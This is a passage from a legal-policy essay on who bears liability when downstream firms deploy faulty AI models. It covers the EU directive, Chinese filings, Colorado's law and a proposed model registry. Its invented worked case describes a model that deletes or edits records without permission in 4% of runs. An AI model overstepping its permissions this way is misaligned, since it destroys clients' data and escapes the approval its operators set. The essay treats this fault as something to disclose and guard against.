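Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, including its instructions and warnings. If the service clearly told the household customer to approve each deletion, and made this easy, a court might find it safe enough. But under the directive's recitals, a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A sentence in a report on the developer's website would help very little, since household customers are unlikely to see it.

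Publishing the 4% figure could remove one of the developer's defences. In many member states, though not Finland, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that measured the fault before release cannot prove that.

An injured person may not need the published report. Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its internal test results. The court can require the developer to present this evidence in an easily understandable form. If the developer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. Reed Smith notes that court-ordered disclosure is a major change for countries where claimants have had little access to a company's documents. American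 litigants already have broad rights to obtain documents from each other.

Article 15 prevents manufacturers from excluding or limiting their liability to the injured person by contract. An "as is" clause would not defeat the household customer's claim, whether or not the customer knew about it. The developer, reseller and integrator can still agree among themselves who will ultimately bear the loss.

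### The integrator's position in Europe and America

The AI Act and the directive leave the integrator in the worked case mainly facing claims under national contract and tort law. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw a proposal for common EU rules on fault-based AI claims, so the details differ between countries. If a claim depends on carelessness, a court would have to decide what a careful integrator would have found out, much as an American court would.

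A court could expect more of a European integrator because it has a right to documentation. An American integrator can say that the developer's public report did not mention the fault and that the integrator had no right to demand more. A European integrator could have requested the documentation, and a developer that signed the code should normally have answered within two weeks. If the integrator's service edits valuable records without supervision, it would be hard to justify not sending that request. An integrator that asked about the model's limitations and received no answer would be in a much better position, and its email would be useful evidence against the developer.

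The client may learn less under European law than under California's. It can read California's transparency report, but the most useful European documentation may go only to the integrator. Unless the service is high-risk, the provisions discussed here do not require the integrator to pass the 4% figure on to the client.

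## What would a registry need before a filing could count as notice?

A filing could fairly count as notice if a firm could look up a product it had bought and quickly find a dated warning about the exact model version inside it. The registers planned in New York and Illinois won't allow this, because they will list only which developers have filed. A legislature that built a better registry would still have to decide the legal effect of its entries, which would determine who pays to have them read and who bears the loss if nobody reads them.

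### What each entry should contain

The table shows how the developer's report in the worked case might look in such a registry. The entries are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry in the worked case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | A code for this exact version, never reused | A firm reads about one version and runs another |
| Link to the source | The fine-tuner's entry links to the developer's | A firm using the modified model never finds the original warning |
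| Dated warnings and corrections | 1 March: 4% of test runs. 1 June: 12% of jobs lasting over an hour | Nobody can prove what the web page said when the integrator signed up |
| Permitted uses | Drafting and research; changes to records only with a person's approval | The restriction sits in a contract the integrator never saw |
| Known failures | Edits or deletes files without permission; have a person approve each change | "May produce errors" gives the reader no idea which precaution to take |
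| Product search | The name of the records service leads to the model's entry | The client doesn't know which model to look up |

Each version of a model needs its own identifier because a hosted model can change after a customer has tested it. For an open-weight model, the registry could compute the identifier from the weights file, so a firm could confirm that it has the original by checking for a match. Any alteration would change the identifier without showing which model the copy came from, so a modified model also needs a link to its source.

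Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for registering AI projects on campus, already requires such a link. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model must give that model's name, official website and any government filing number. A public registry could similarly reject entries that leave the source blank. It couldn't stop a fine-tuner from posting an unregistered copy elsewhere, and the law should not treat a firm that downloads that copy as knowing what the original entry contains. Even with a link, a firm using a modified version would learn only which faults to test for.

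The registry itself should keep every dated version of an entry, so that nobody has to rely on the developer's files. As in the California land cases, an entry should count as notice only once a search would find it. Firms also need time to respond, but an integrator with 14 days to act on a correction would run another 700 jobs in the meantime, so a serious fault calls for a direct alert as well.

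A redaction could hide the danger that matters to the integrator. Suppose the developer withheld its test result on record changes for cybersecurity reasons. It should still disclose in the entry that a result about unauthorised changes has been omitted, so that the integrator knows what to ask. The integrator should have notice only of what it can read, and a developer that refuses to answer the question should not be able to rely on the filing for that subject. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would also require developers to keep test results and incident records for at least six years, and would allow a court to draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

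### How China connects products to filed models

China already has a system that connects many AI products to the models inside them. Providers must file or register services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), providers file generative AI services with the Administration, the national internet regulator, while apps that directly call an already filed model register with a local office. By 31 October 2026, China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 796 filed services and 481 registrations at the end of February, so registrations had almost doubled in eight months.

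The regulator's notice also requires apps already live to display the name of the model they use and its filing or launch number. The number must appear prominently or on the product details page. In the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's local guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, displaying the number is optional, but the national notice uses mandatory language.

Under the Guangzhou guide, a firm that registers without filing does not have to submit a safety assessment report, presumably because the underlying model has already been assessed. A fine-tuner might not qualify for registration, since it has changed the model instead of only calling it.

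The integrator in the worked case might not have to register. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the measures behind the system, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The law firm Han Kun (2023) thought the measures could still cover a service sold to businesses if those businesses used it to serve the public. It also thought they could cover a firm that wraps someone else's model in its own product.

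For some iPhones, a person who knows only which phone they bought can use Chinese government records to find out which AI models it uses. IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) reports that the records for the iPhone 15 Pro and later phones now list the filing numbers of three AI models. etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) identifies these as Apple Intelligence and Alibaba's Tongyi Wanxiang and Tongyi Qianwen.

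The number for Tongyi Qianwen ends in 20230901, which looks like a date three years before the phone records changed. If Alibaba has used the same number for later versions, it identifies only the service, and a buyer could not use it to work out which version's faults apply.

Chinese firms also have practical reasons to consult the list. Companies applying for an AI subsidy in the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area must prove that the model service they use has been filed, and the instructions show where to look it up.

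The system would do less to warn the client. The safety assessment goes to officials, and the Guangzhou guide describes publishing only the filing numbers, so the client could learn which model edits its records without learning that the model exceeds its permissions in 4% of runs. A filing number is also not purely a sign of safety. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that the rules also require providers to respect "core socialist values" and avoid prohibited content.

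### Colorado's rule on public release notes

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that materially influences decisions about individuals in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. A developer must notify each deployer of material updates and changes to the software's limitations within a reasonable time. It can put the details in public release notes, but only if it also tells each deployer directly about the release.

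The developer must also make documentation available to each deployer, including:

- intended uses and known harmful uses
- known limitations and circumstances in which nobody should use the software
- instructions for monitoring and human review
- the information the deployer needs for its own disclosures to consumers, with notice if the developer withholds any of it.

It must keep version identifiers, changelogs and the notices it sends for at least three years. A person who loses out in a covered decision can ask the deployer for the software's name, version number and developer, so the search again starts from the product. The deployer must supply these details only if the developer has given it the necessary information.

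The law replaces Colorado's 2024 AI act, which never took effect. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reports that legislators had already delayed the old act from February to June 2026 when xAI sued in April. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the replacement on 14 May. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

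ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. DLA Piper (2026) notes that California's privacy regulations on automated decisions place no similar documentation duty on developers.

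The Colorado duty may not extend all the way up the supply chain. Suppose the integrator turned its records service into a tool for ranking job applicants. As the tool's developer, it would owe documentation to the employers using it. The firm that trained the underlying model would not have this duty if it did not actually know that the integrator had built the model into such a tool. A firm that sells through resellers may well not know, and the rule gives it a reason not to ask.

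Anyone who sells or licenses covered software counts as a developer, but the documentation duty applies to software "developed by the developer," so it is unclear what a reseller of someone else's tool has to provide.

The law also gives developers a reason to document their software properly. It generally voids contract terms that make one side pay for the other's part in unlawful discrimination, but a developer that met its documentation duties can still rely on such a term if the deployer used the software in a way the developer did not intend.

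### Proposals for better safety documentation

Congress has considered a public registry in the FRONTIER Act, but the July version would have registered developers rather than models. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the documents themselves and proposes that each major model release have a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The safety case would also cover unexpected capabilities found during training. Independent auditors would check developers' work, and a federal programme would certify companies that complied and cap their liability.

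The cap follows the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the American nuclear industry's liability to the maximum insurance available to it. A cap on that scale would not affect the client's $2 million claim. After a much larger disaster, it could leave victims uncompensated for part of their losses.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system is a public catalogue that gives each known software security flaw its own identifier. Kierans and colleagues think it suits AI built for specific high-risk jobs better than general-purpose models, whose dangerous capabilities may be impossible to remove without retraining. But the fault in the worked case is specific and testable, and a firm can guard against it even if the developer cannot fix it. A registry could give the fault an identifier and list it under the original model and every modified version that shares it.

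Their evidence comes from nuclear energy, aviation, health care and cybersecurity, so it does not show how much AI documentation would reduce accidents. They accept that documentation may slow development at first. They also argue that courts can treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable practice. If so, a widely used registry form could affect negligence cases before any legislature makes filing count as notice.

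### The cost of expecting everyone to search

If 5,000 integrators each read ten safety reports, and each report took two hours, they would spend 100,000 hours, which would cost $20 million at $200 an hour. If developers revised each report four times a year and each revision took 15 minutes to read, the integrators would spend another 50,000 hours a year.

The table compares this with shorter registry entries and with an alert about a single fault. It assumes that each entry or alert takes six minutes to read and that 500 of the integrators use the affected model.

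| What firms read | Calculation | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ten full reports each | 5,000 × 10 × 2 | 100,000 |
| Ten short registry entries each | 5,000 × 10 × 0.1 | 5,000 |
| One alert about a model they use | 500 × 0.1 | 50 |

The comparison makes the alert look better than it is, because the alert covers only one fault and comes too late to help a firm choose a model. But firms could read 100 alerts of this size in the time it would take them to read the short entries. It makes sense to expect firms to read a short entry before deploying a model and to rely on alerts after that.

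Each integrator's share of the full reading would take 20 hours and cost $4,000. On the earlier figures, adopting human approval saved the integrator a net $40,000 in the first year, so the reading would be worthwhile if it had more than a 10% chance of leading to that change.

A registry also needs staff to maintain its records and search system. Section 1428, in the New York State Senate's published text, requires large developers to share the cost of administering New York's frontier AI article. A state could fund a model registry the same way.

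### Four legal effects a legislature could choose

Under conclusive constructive notice, the law would treat every downstream firm as knowing whatever a proper search would reveal, as recording statutes do with deeds. Downstream firms would have to pay for searches or bear the consequences of not searching. The developer would benefit because an integrator could no longer claim that it had never received a filed warning. The client could also more easily prove its case against the integrator, unless the statute also treated the client as having notice.

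A rebuttable presumption of knowledge would let a firm avoid that result by proving a good excuse. The statute would need to define that excuse carefully, because the presumption would achieve very little if a firm could rebut it by proving that nobody there had opened the entry. A firm should have to show that a reasonable search would have missed the entry or that the entry did not make the danger clear. Downstream firms would still pay for most of the searching and would need to keep records of it, but the rule would protect a firm with an untraceable copy.

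A defence for firms that searched would resemble the "all appropriate inquiries" rule for contaminated land. A firm would qualify if it checked the registry before deployment, acted on what it found and kept up with corrections. It would not then be liable for failing to discover anything else. Firms would pay for their own searches. If the developer had failed to file the fault, the client might recover nothing from a careful integrator and would have to pursue the developer instead. A firm that had not searched could not use the defence, but the client would still have to prove it was negligent.

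A duty to notify known users would put most of the burden on developers and resellers. It would protect integrators from faults they might never have heard about, and their clients would benefit if the integrators acted on the warnings. "Known users" should include account holders and anyone who signs up for alerts about a particular model, so that firms that download open weights could receive warnings without every downloader having to give a name. The duty would also help developers that complied, because an integrator that received an alert could hardly deny having notice of the fault.

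The table applies each rule to the worked case. It assumes that the developer filed the 4% figure and the advice on human approval, that neither the reseller nor the integrator looked at the filing, and that the fine-tuner published its version without the warning or a link to the source.

| Legal effect | Reseller | Integrator | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive notice | Counts as knowing the danger, so it probably should have warned the integrator | Probably negligent for allowing edits without approval; has no notice if it used the unlinked fine-tuned copy | Counts as knowing the warning it left out, and is probably liable |
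| Rebuttable presumption | Probably cannot rebut it, because it knew the model's name | Same as the reseller, but can probably rebut it if it used the unlinked copy | Cannot rebut it, because it worked from the developer's release |
| Defence for firms that searched | No defence; ordinary seller rules apply | No defence, but the client must still prove negligence | No defence, and leaving out the warning counts against it |
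| Duty to notify known users | In breach if it received an alert and did not forward it | Probably negligent if it ignored an alert; better placed if none arrived | In breach if it knew who its users were and did not warn them |

Under every rule, the client must also prove causation and a kind of damage that the law compensates. A legislature would need to consider existing seller protections too. Protection under Texas's innocent-seller statute, for example, depends on the seller's actual knowledge, so a reseller might stay protected even if filings counted as conclusive notice, unless the state amended the statute.

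The fairest combination is probably to require developers to notify known users and to give a defence to firms that searched the registry. The developer already has the test results and can write one warning for everyone, and the integrator has good reason to search before giving a model access to client records. Conclusive notice would be easier to justify if it applied only to firms using models for listed risky tasks, and only once the registry's links had proved reliable.

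### Objections from small firms, readers and security researchers

Small firms could end up responsible for models they cannot properly test. The Future of Life Institute's bill includes a finding that downstream companies have "limited ability to test, safeguard, or avoid" harms from the underlying model. A fifty-run trial would probably reveal the fault that occurs in 4% of runs, but would have only about a 0.5% chance of revealing one that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

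A registry can reduce this problem by telling small firms about faults they could not have found themselves. An integrator can then require a person to approve changes without first repeating the developer's tests. But the law should treat the integrator as knowing only the faults that the developer filed. Responsibility for an unfiled fault should stay with the developer if it knew about the fault or should have found it.

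Developers could also bury a serious warning in a very long filing. Justice Jackson made a similar complaint about expecting farmers to read the whole Federal Register. A legislature could discourage this by counting only the short field for known failures as notice, so that a warning on page 140 of an attachment would not help the developer. A developer might then fill that field with 300 trivial faults, so the registry could require developers to list the most serious ones first, each with its measured rate and a precaution. A court could still apply the model bill's test for warnings and ask whether the entry was good enough to let downstream firms avoid the harm.

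The hardest objection is that details useful to an integrator would also help an attacker, such as the exact instructions that make a model delete protected files. But the developer can often describe the result and the precaution without revealing the method. For example, an entry could read, "The model sometimes deletes files without permission, so have a person approve deletions." An integrator could act on that, and it would give an attacker little help.

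If even that would reveal too much, the developer could delay publication while it fixes the model. Kierans and colleagues note that coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity gives developers time to repair a flaw before the public learns of it. Delay works for a hosted model but not for open-weight copies already in use. The developer could warn registered users in confidence, but some firms would hear nothing. Secrecy may be justified in such a case, but the developer should not then be able to claim that those firms had notice.
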